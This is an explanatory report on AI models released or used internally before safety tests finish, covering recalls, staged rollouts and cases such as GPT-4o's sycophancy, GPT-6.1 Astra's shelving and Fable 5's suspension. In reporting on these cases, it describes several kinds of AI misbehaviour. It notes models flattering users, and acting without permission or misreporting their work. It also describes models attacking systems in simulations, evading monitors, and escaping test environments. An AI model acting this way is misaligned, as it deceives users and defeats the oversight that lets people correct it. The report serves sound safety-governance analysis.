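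Withdrawing a model can disrupt these dependent products. When Microsoft pulled WizardLM-2, it also removed the group's older models, which people had been downloading more than 100,000 times a month. According to Wiggers, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, complained that this had broken a number of open-source projects. A developer that expects this reaction has a reason to wait for stronger evidence before withdrawing a model.

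### Copies the developer can't withdraw

Microsoft removed WizardLM-2 within hours, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, or after a day, according to Wiggers. The removal came too late, because several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere.

The group had released two of the three planned sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source licences of this kind as granting a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, modify and redistribute. Microsoft therefore probably had little legal basis for demanding the copies back, even if it could have found them all.

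Copies still in use would have been difficult to find. The hosting company OctoAI had offered the largest released model, WizardLM-2 8x22B, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and kept it available after the withdrawal, so a search for "WizardLM" might have missed it. In July 2026, more than two years later, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B* showed 9,808 downloads of one re-uploaded copy in the previous month, though that figure may include repeated and automated downloads. The copy's model card repeats Microsoft's original description and doesn't mention the missed test.

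According to the *WizardLM-2 8x22B* listing on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosting companies, no provider has served the model since 18 November 2026. At least one company was therefore still serving the withdrawn model about 31 months after its release, though not necessarily without a break.

The model may have been harmless. OctoAI had another company, Vijil, test it, and published the scores in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, against 89.46 for the base model from which the group had made it. Base models usually have little or no safety training, so they are easy to outscore. OctoAI also gave a score of 92.93 for Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, but that figure doesn't match its category scores, which average 98.49. WizardLM-2's category scores have about the same average.

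OctoAI was selling access to the model and Vijil was selling the tests, so both had a commercial interest in the results. The tests covered insults, threats, profanity and similar output, but not skills such as hacking. Still, they are a reminder that calling a model "untested" means its risks are unknown, not that it is dangerous. If the results had been terrible, Microsoft could have done little about the copies.

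### Do safety results carry over to derivatives?

People also alter the copies. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) reports about 2,700 models on Hugging Face tagged as derivatives of four small open-weight models. So if a developer releases weights before finishing its tests, hundreds of derivatives of the untested version may soon be in circulation.

Chae and colleagues argue that a safety result applies only to the release and checkpoint the developer tested. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, and someone can deliberately remove them by editing the weights. The original developer usually has no practical way to monitor or repair the models others make from its own. Chae and colleagues therefore want anyone who fine-tunes a model, merges it with another or trains a new one on its answers to evaluate the resulting model and write new safety documentation instead of copying the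 original.

The best measurements of this effect come from Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two collections of ordinary questions and answers with the safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run five times with different random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave each model 440 harmful requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

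In every case, fine-tuning on this harmless material made the model substantially more willing to help with harmful requests. One recipe scored 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440. So a safety result may not carry over even between two models fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings.

The drop in safety seems to come more from the new material than from training itself. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions, its safety fell much less. A derivative trained on text that resembles the original model's output may therefore keep more of its safety behaviour, but this would need to be tested. The experiments used small models and an automated grader that sometimes disagrees with people, so the exact scores may not apply to larger systems.

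Derivatives of the same model can differ greatly in safety. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with derivatives adapted for medicine. The rate of unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions rose from 1.6% in the original to 61.2% in the UltraMedical derivative, but only to 4.8% in another medical derivative. Anyone relying on the original's rate would have greatly underestimated how often UltraMedical responds unsafely, though they would have been roughly right about the other derivative.

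UltraMedical did better in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), which found it consistently safer than the general model it was compared with. The medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than the general models they were compared with. The two papers may have tested different sizes of UltraMedical, and controlling a robot is a different task from answering medical questions. So fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe, but a good safety result in one use is poor evidence that the model is safe in another.

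Chae and colleagues' rule would be hard to apply in full because many derivatives are hobby projects, and nobody will run a full evaluation on all 2,700. The minimum they recommend is a spot check of key safety scenarios, which would catch the worst cases but can easily miss a smaller decline. In 20 questions like those in the medical study, a model with UltraMedical's 61.2% rate of unsafe answers would give about 12, while a model with a rate of 4.8% would give none about 37% of the time.

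Better documentation would help users decide which derivatives need more testing. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and reported safety-specific fields for 376. That figure probably overstates how many had been tested, because the search used keywords as general as "capabilities" and "environment". They also found that safety sections often warn broadly about harmful content without describing any test. Their proposed replacement is more specific about a model's ancestry but makes numerical safety results optional.

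Even a carefully made derivative is harder to assess when its base model is untested. In their template, Chae and colleagues ask whether the maker compared the derivative's safety with the base model's. If the base model's developer never finished testing it, the derivative's maker has to test both models or skip the comparison.

### Has an unfinished test led to documented harm?

None of the accounts of WizardLM-2 links an injury, crime or financial loss to its missing toxicity test. Kahn and Nolan's articles on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, Nolan's on Grok 4, and the post about GPT-5.4 Pro don't link any such harm to incomplete testing either. The case for finishing tests on time therefore rests on the risk of harm rather than on a known accident.

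The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because harm from releasing a version before its tests are finished would be hard to trace. Someone would have to show which version gave the harmful answer, that the unfinished test would have revealed the fault, and that the developer would then have held the version back. Outsiders often can't tell which version gave an answer, and if the developer never finishes the test, nobody can be sure what it would have revealed. A fault can also reach users because no planned test covered it, as happened with the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

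The Monday company could make tracing easier by recording which version produced each answer and, where privacy rules allow, keeping the answers until the biology study is finished. If the study then showed that a version could give dangerous help, staff could search the stored answers to find out whether anyone had received it.

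## How can a release be limited, and withdrawn if the tests fail?

A developer that releases a version before finishing its tests can still limit how many people use it, what they can do with it, and how long it stays available. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out an early plan for such limits. It defines a "deployment correction" as any restriction a developer places on a model already in service, and describes five kinds: blocking or approving particular users, capping how much people can use the model, weakening or removing some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down.

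Much of their advice is about preparation. The developer should decide in advance what evidence will trigger a restriction, who can order it, and what customers will use instead. In one of their examples, a company finds that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it, and moves everyone else back to the previous generation. They also want contracts to permit such restrictions, so that customers expect them.

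O'Brien and colleagues wrote about dangers found only after launch. A conditional release is easier to plan for, because the company knows which test might go badly and when the result is due. In the Monday example, the company can write down before launch what it will do with version 12 if the biology study fails.

### What each control does

| Control | What it does | What triggers it | How it fails |
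|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Keeps the version from the next group of users | A missing or failed test result | It checks only the tests on its list, or a manager overrides it |
| Small share of traffic | Sends a few per cent of users to the new version | The launch itself; the share grows if the measurements look good | Rare or slow harms don't show up |
| Named users only | Admits people or firms the developer has approved | An application and an identity check | Approved users behave differently from the public, or somebody steals an account |
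| Disabled functions | Blocks certain requests or tools | A fixed rule, or a classifier that flags a request | Users get around the block, or it stops legitimate work |
| Expiry date | Takes the version offline on a set day | The date | Somebody keeps extending it |
| Rollback | Returns users to an earlier version | A bad result, user reports or an official order | It takes time, and the earlier version may have the same fault |

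An expiry date is the only one of these that withdraws a version even if nobody has noticed a problem. If version 12 receives 5% of a million daily requests and expires after 14 days, it can answer at most 700,000 requests. Two extensions of the same length would triple that. The date also has to fall before the company shuts down version 11, so that the company can switch back to it.

Somebody also needs the authority to use these controls. O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord, which any worker on a Toyota production line could pull to stop the line. The Monday company could let any engineer on duty withdraw version 12 but allow only the head of safety to restore it, since the company can reverse a mistaken withdrawal within hours but can never take back a dangerous answer. Some decisions are too fast for people. A filter has to stop a pathogen design before the user reads it,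 so O'Brien and colleagues would automate that decision and leave people to deal with whatever the thresholds didn't anticipate.

### Why a small trial can miss a rare harm

Limits on users and days reduce the expected number of failures in proportion. The table again assumes a million requests a day.

| Rollout | Requests answered | Failures if the rate is 1 in 10,000 | Failures if the rate is 1 in 100,000 |
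|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone for 21 days | 21 million | 2,100 | 210 |
| 5% of traffic for 21 days | 1.05 million | 105 | About 10 |
| 5% of traffic for 7 days | 350,000 | 35 | 3 or 4 |
| 1% of traffic for 3 days | 30,000 | 3 | 0.3 |

The smallest trial is 700 times safer than the full launch, but it also provides only 1/700 of the evidence, because a fault is detected only when it affects someone. If the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the three-day trial has about a 74% chance of producing no failures, even though the same fault would occur ten times a day after a full launch.

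For a trial to reveal a fault, someone also has to notice and report it. Suppose a fault affects one request in 10,000, and one affected user in 50 reports it. The fault would occur about three times in the smallest trial, with about a 94% chance that the company receives no reports. After a full launch, the company would receive roughly two reports a day. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may not appear in three days however many people take part. A trial can keep exposure low while the biology study finishes, but it can't replace the study.

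How the company picks the 5% matters too. If it picks requests at random, a customer who sends 20 requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer from version 12. If it picks customers instead, 95% of them never get answers from it, and the company knows whom to contact if the study fails.

A trial can be limited to named users, such as approved hospitals and security firms. They are unlikely to ask for help with a weapon, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence of what will happen when anybody can sign up. A trial with a random sample of the public would at least include malicious users in their usual proportion.

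### GPT-4o: the update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

OpenAI had put the update through its normal launch checks. Automated tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it.

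Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about a change in its tone and style. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and OpenAI had no launch test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' concerns because the trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

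A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI catch the update's sycophancy. The test used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between answers, and people often prefer to be told that they are right. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the update's training, which it thinks weakened the signal that had held sycophancy in check. So the test partly measured what the training had rewarded, and adding users would only have made that measurement more precise.

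OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced it that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. The first users had the update for about three days before any fix, and for about five before the old version was fully back. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's statement at the time, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

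OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It said it was adding sycophancy tests, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and might let volunteers try some updates before launch. It also promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations. The change to blocking rules is the most important, because the tests missed the problem and the testers who sensed it lacked the authority to stop the launch. Under a rule like the Andon cord, their complaint would have stopped the launch until somebody had worked out what felt off.

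### GPT-6.1 Astra: a launch that OpenAI stopped

Seventeen months later, OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported on 29 September that the company had shelved the model after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done.

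Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which Jain doesn't identify in the published remarks. OpenAI had been trying to make the model less likely to give up on hard tasks. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it succeeded, but the model also sometimes continued without asking permission. Training for persistence could plausibly produce both results.

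Stopping GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier decision than the one OpenAI faced with GPT-4o, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI learned from the earlier case. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had to weigh testers' impressions against good scores, while GPT-6.1 Astra's scores were bad. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it already had a strong model on sale and wouldn't disappoint customers by taking GPT-6.1 away. The case shows that OpenAI will stop a launch when a test goes badly, but not what it would do today if the tests looked fine and a few experienced people were uneasy.

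Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that later in 2026 Anthropic postponed some other launches because its safeguards weren't strong enough.

### When the tests can't rule out a danger level

Large developers define levels of dangerous ability and attach stronger safeguards to the higher ones. If tests can't show whether a model has reached a higher level, a developer following a precautionary rule applies the stricter safeguards until it can rule the danger out.

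The biology study on version 12 was inconclusive. If the company restricted a model only when a study proved it dangerous, version 12 would go unrestricted. So would almost any model tested with too few participants, since a small study can hardly prove anything. Under the precautionary rule, an inconclusive study leaves the restrictions in place, which gives the company a reason to pay for a larger study.

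Anthropic applied the rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections include stronger security against theft of the weights, classifiers that screen for weapons-related content, and better detection of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections but couldn't clearly rule this out, so it released the model with them and called them "precautionary and provisional". It could relax them if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

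A developer can rule out a safety level only if it has defined that level, and a precautionary rule is weaker when the company that applies it can also rewrite the levels. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including tests for early warning signs, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Opus 4, it said it had ruled out ASL-4. Its policy at the time contained general thresholds for that level but not the promised warning-sign tests. The company regarded the 2023 promise as outdated.

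OpenAI faced the same uncertainty with GPT-6 Astra before launch. Its highest level for hacking is called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all use of it as an agent, which means using it for tasks it carries out step by step with tools. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading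 developer slowing a model specifically over hacking.

Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. If OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening security, it would have handled a Critical model under weaker rules for those weeks.

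OpenAI released Astra two days later, in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the head start was meant to let businesses fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

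The general release therefore depends heavily on the safeguards that block access to those functions. OpenAI reports that in its jailbreak tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests. At that rate, an attacker making ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring, so the figure mainly shows why the model's own refusals would not be enough by themselves.

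OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and stops actions that look unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. Neither post gives an expiry date for the release. OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

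Even effective restrictions of this kind block some legitimate requests. Suppose 100 of a million daily requests are harmful and a filter catches 95 of them. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops about 10,000 legitimate requests a day, or roughly 105 for every harmful request it catches. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

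Users also need to know that a limit exists, because a tester who doesn't know will mistake it for a weakness of the model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic reversed some hidden restrictions a day after the model's launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

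Fable 5's later suspension had a different cause. Anthropic released the model to the public with strong safeguards on 9 June 2026. On the same day, it released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control rules. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

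The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their method led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found in its tests that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. The company argued that a narrow bypass was not a reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public has heard mostly Anthropic's side.

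As far as is known, no unfinished test caused the suspension. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. The case is more useful as an example of how a model is withdrawn. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and it logged the first failure at 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived (Willison, 2026). The script received an error rather than an answer from an older model. Anthropic's other models still worked, but customers had to switch to them.

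Access returned on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the cut-off, though McCann (2026) counts 19 days in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*. Until 7 July, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. After that, they needed usage credits. Anthropic gave no date for Fable 5's return to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. A new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. When Anthropic blocks a request, it now tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8. This keeps doubtful requests away from the stronger model, though Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the flaws in the Amazon report.

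The shutdown was much broader than the order because Anthropic had no way to admit or exclude users by nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of AI users. Safety recalls face the same problem, since a company that can't identify its biology users, for instance, can't withdraw a model from them alone.

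### What a withdrawal costs

O'Brien and colleagues warned that shutting down a model could break customers' products, drive customers to competitors, and in some industries lead to deaths. The past shutdowns they cited were of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, after three days, which was too soon for many businesses to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more products relied on them. This is an argument for short expiry dates, because withdrawing a version in its first week disrupts less than in its third month.

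Customers can prepare for a recall by keeping a fallback. For critical services, O'Brien and colleagues suggest an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, with the plan written into the contract. A hospital, for example, needs to know its fallback in advance, because it will have trouble using one it first learns about on the day of a recall.

The earlier model may also be less safe. If OpenAI had to withdraw GPT-6 Astra and return everyone to GPT-5.6 Sol, users would get a model that did worse in safety tests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Sol refused 59% of forbidden hacking requests, while Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation, without production safeguards, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. On more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, Astra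 received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

All of those figures come from OpenAI, which was about to sell Astra, and outside evidence is less one-sided. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol, in simulations, to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. Astra is also better at hacking. The right response therefore depends on the fault. If Astra's safeguards failed and attackers were using its hacking skill, going back to Sol would give them a weaker tool. If the problem were mild, such as flattery, a rollback might do more harm than good, and changing the system prompt could be a better first step. O'Brien and colleagues note that the previous version may have the same fault, in which case the developer may have to withdraw both.

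The company should compare versions 11 and 12 before it launches version 12. If version 11 is easier to talk out of refusing, it might be better to keep version 12 and block all biology questions until the larger study is finished.

### Which of the 2023 proposals have developers adopted?

Developers now do much of what *Deployment corrections* recommended, although nothing in their announcements shows that they got the ideas from the paper. OpenAI limits Astra's hacking functions to approved users, makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky, and uses a monitor that automatically stops suspicious tasks. Anthropic has a fallback model for blocked requests and keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. *Deployment corrections* also recommended a permanent team to watch for incidents, like the 24-hour security centres that many companies run. OpenAI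 has a 24-hour programme for investigating newly found jailbreaks, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was setting up a team to watch its reporting channels day and night.

Agreed thresholds are less developed. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 report, repeated that restrictions need thresholds set in advance and continuous monitoring to show when a model crosses them. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures against jailbreaks in the worst class as soon as it confirms their severity.

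The scale covers only jailbreaks, so the Monday company couldn't use it to decide what to do when a late biology study has a bad result. It also doesn't specify how severe a jailbreak must be before the developer withdraws the whole model instead of adding another filter.

O'Brien and colleagues also proposed that, after a serious shutdown, a developer should be able to make a binding commitment to keep the model offline until an independent reviewer approves its return. Fable 5's return came closest to this. The government decided when to lift its order, and by Anthropic's account the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But the government, not Anthropic, imposed that condition, and Anthropic objected that the process was not transparent or clear. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it decided for itself what had gone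 wrong and what it had to fix before the next update.

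## What happens when developers use a model internally before testing is done?

A developer's own staff may keep using a model version after it has been rolled back for customers, and they usually had it before customers did. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, examines the risks of this internal deployment and how developers could govern it.

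Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* dates the first internal use to 24 February 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back until June. A safety check timed to the public launch would have come more than three months after staff started using the model.

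The Monday company could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If its engineers had been writing code with the 13 February checkpoint since the company saved it, they would have used it for 17 days by the time version 12 launched.

### Which risks begin inside the company?

Staff may get a more powerful tool than customers do. Stix and colleagues point out that an internal model can have different safeguards and permissions from the public one, and that its developer can use it for especially valuable tasks, such as building the next model.

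A small number of users can also use a model heavily. Suppose the Monday company lets 60 automated agents run experiments with version 12, each taking 200 actions an hour around the clock. They would take about four million actions in 14 days. If one action in 100,000 were unauthorised, that would be about 40 unauthorised actions, possibly on machines that hold the company's code and weights.

Stix and colleagues are most worried about scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If a company used such a system to automate AI research, the system could gather resources and influence its successors without anyone noticing. In their other scenario, a company gains so much power from AI research done out of public view that democratic institutions can no longer keep it in check.

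Anthropic also expects some of these risks to be greater inside the company. One claim in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers certain kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. For these kinds, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from outside use unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

For deliberate misuse, the public launch usually matters more than internal use, because a company can vet its staff but almost anybody can open a customer account. So the Monday company's biology study is most urgent before the launch, while the long computer tasks are most urgent before staff let agents work with the model unsupervised. An employee with an unfiltered model could also misuse it, so this division isn't perfect.

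Under positive recall, the old factory rule, manufacturers treated the inside of the company as safe. Stix and colleagues look instead to work on pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where the danger can start in the laboratory. The rules for those industries require risk evaluations, limit internal access and use, and make developers share safety-critical information with particular parties. These industries are a better comparison than factories for a model that works on its own successor, because a factory part doesn't help design the next one.

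Stix and colleagues propose that developers test models for scheming before using them internally and give staff different levels of access according to need. Developers would also write a system card for cleared staff and relevant government agencies before internal deployment. A technical team and a separate board would oversee the process.

In 2025 their case rested mostly on scenarios, and they acknowledged how little outsiders knew about internal use. There is more evidence now. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists a report of 9 October 2026 with examples of unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer in which models from several developers escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Those escapes show that requiring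 tests before internal use is not enough, because a developer has to run a model to test it. The test environment therefore needs containment before the first test starts.

### When does internal use call for a risk report?

In a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model. In the report, the developer should describe the safeguards and remaining risks and argue that the model is safe to deploy. To keep the work manageable, developers can generally focus on their most capable or riskiest internal model. The guide offers one report format for the rules in California, New York and the European Union, and suggests sharing most of the details about insider threats with regulators confidentially.

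A risk report can include every required section and still be evasive. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz values the risk reports that developers have published, but doesn't know how to write requirements for them that a determined company would find hard to game. Facts that an auditor can check, such as which systems a model can reach, would be harder to game than a general argument that the model is safe.

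Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publicly assessing some internal models, but does not require it to do so before staff start using them. Under version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Besides public models, the report covers any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports. The relevant risks are misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. The report automatically includes any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

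Anthropic also promises a separate analysis if such a model appears between reports. It must publish it within 30 days of determining that the model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. The policy sets no deadline for that determination. If the Monday company followed the same rule, gave version 12 to staff on 27 February and made its determination on 20 March, the analysis would be due on 19 April, 51 days after internal use began.

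An internal model that was merely better at helping people make biological weapons wouldn't trigger that analysis, although Anthropic's corresponding rule for public models does include weapons. Leaving weapons out of the internal rule is reasonable if employees are trustworthy and the weights are secure, but someone could steal the weights before any launch.

Anthropic's practice appears to go further than this promise. Its August Risk Report has sections on reviewing models before internal deployment, monitoring staff use, sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model) and classifiers that block actions. The policy also requires later reports to discuss whether past decisions to deploy riskier internal models still seem reasonable. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, which is no longer true of Anthropic. But a company can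 change an internal review more easily than a public commitment, and a discussion months later comes too late to keep staff from using the model.

### How OpenAI paused an internal model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. During this use, the company observed new kinds of failure that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and it paused access.

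OpenAI used those failures to build new evaluations and improve the model's alignment on long tasks. It added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, which can reveal a problem that no single action would. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it. It restored limited access only after making these changes.

According to OpenAI, a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. Suppose a model takes an unwanted action once in 10,000 steps, independently at each step. A 50-step test has about a 0.5% chance of revealing one, compared with about 39% for a 5,000-step task. A hundred short tests would cover as many steps as the long task, but they would miss any failure that appears only after a model has been stuck on a problem for hours.

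If OpenAI had relied only on its old tests, it might well have approved this model, because limited use revealed the failures. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour, so developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause or roll back. That conclusion suits a company that wants to use its models early, and OpenAI is the only source for the account. Still, the account supports a small internal trial after the first tests, with few users and narrow permissions, before staff get full access.

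### What did Anthropic delay in November 2026?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's latest measures voluntary first steps that the company hopes to formalise. Some of the coverage confused the measures with each other.

| Measure | What it holds back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | The initial training of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
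| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model inside Anthropic | While Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Paused general release | The public launch of some new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its classifiers for misuse |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training |

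Johnson connects the six weeks to a public release, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* and Scripps News all report that the period applies to pretraining. Scripps News lists the release pause separately. The passage Johnson quotes from the essay gives no length for the release pause, so the six weeks almost certainly apply to pretraining.

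There is some support for this outside the essay. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". A false statement in such a filing would carry legal risk. The filing also means that the delay wasn't new on 30 November.

The limit on internal deployment changed what Anthropic staff could use in November, but the pretraining delay didn't, because it affects a model that Anthropic hadn't started to train. Anthropic continued to sell new models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November.

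The 14-day wait restricts only the internal use of a model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, explains that it applies to each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. Once Anthropic has cleared such a model for internal use, staff can use it for safety, alignment and security work during the wait. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, says Anthropic may lengthen it, and recommends that legislators require 60 to 90 days.

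The wait reportedly ends on a set date, whether or not particular tests are finished. If version 12 finished training on 27 February, a 14-day wait would end on 13 March, the day its test on long computer tasks is due. If that test ran a day late, researchers could start using version 12 to build version 13 before they had the result. A 60-day wait would last until 28 April and leave time to repeat a test that went wrong.

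The restriction matters because AI already seems to speed up Anthropic's research. METR, which reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to WPXI, METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI itself, though they did not measure its contribution.

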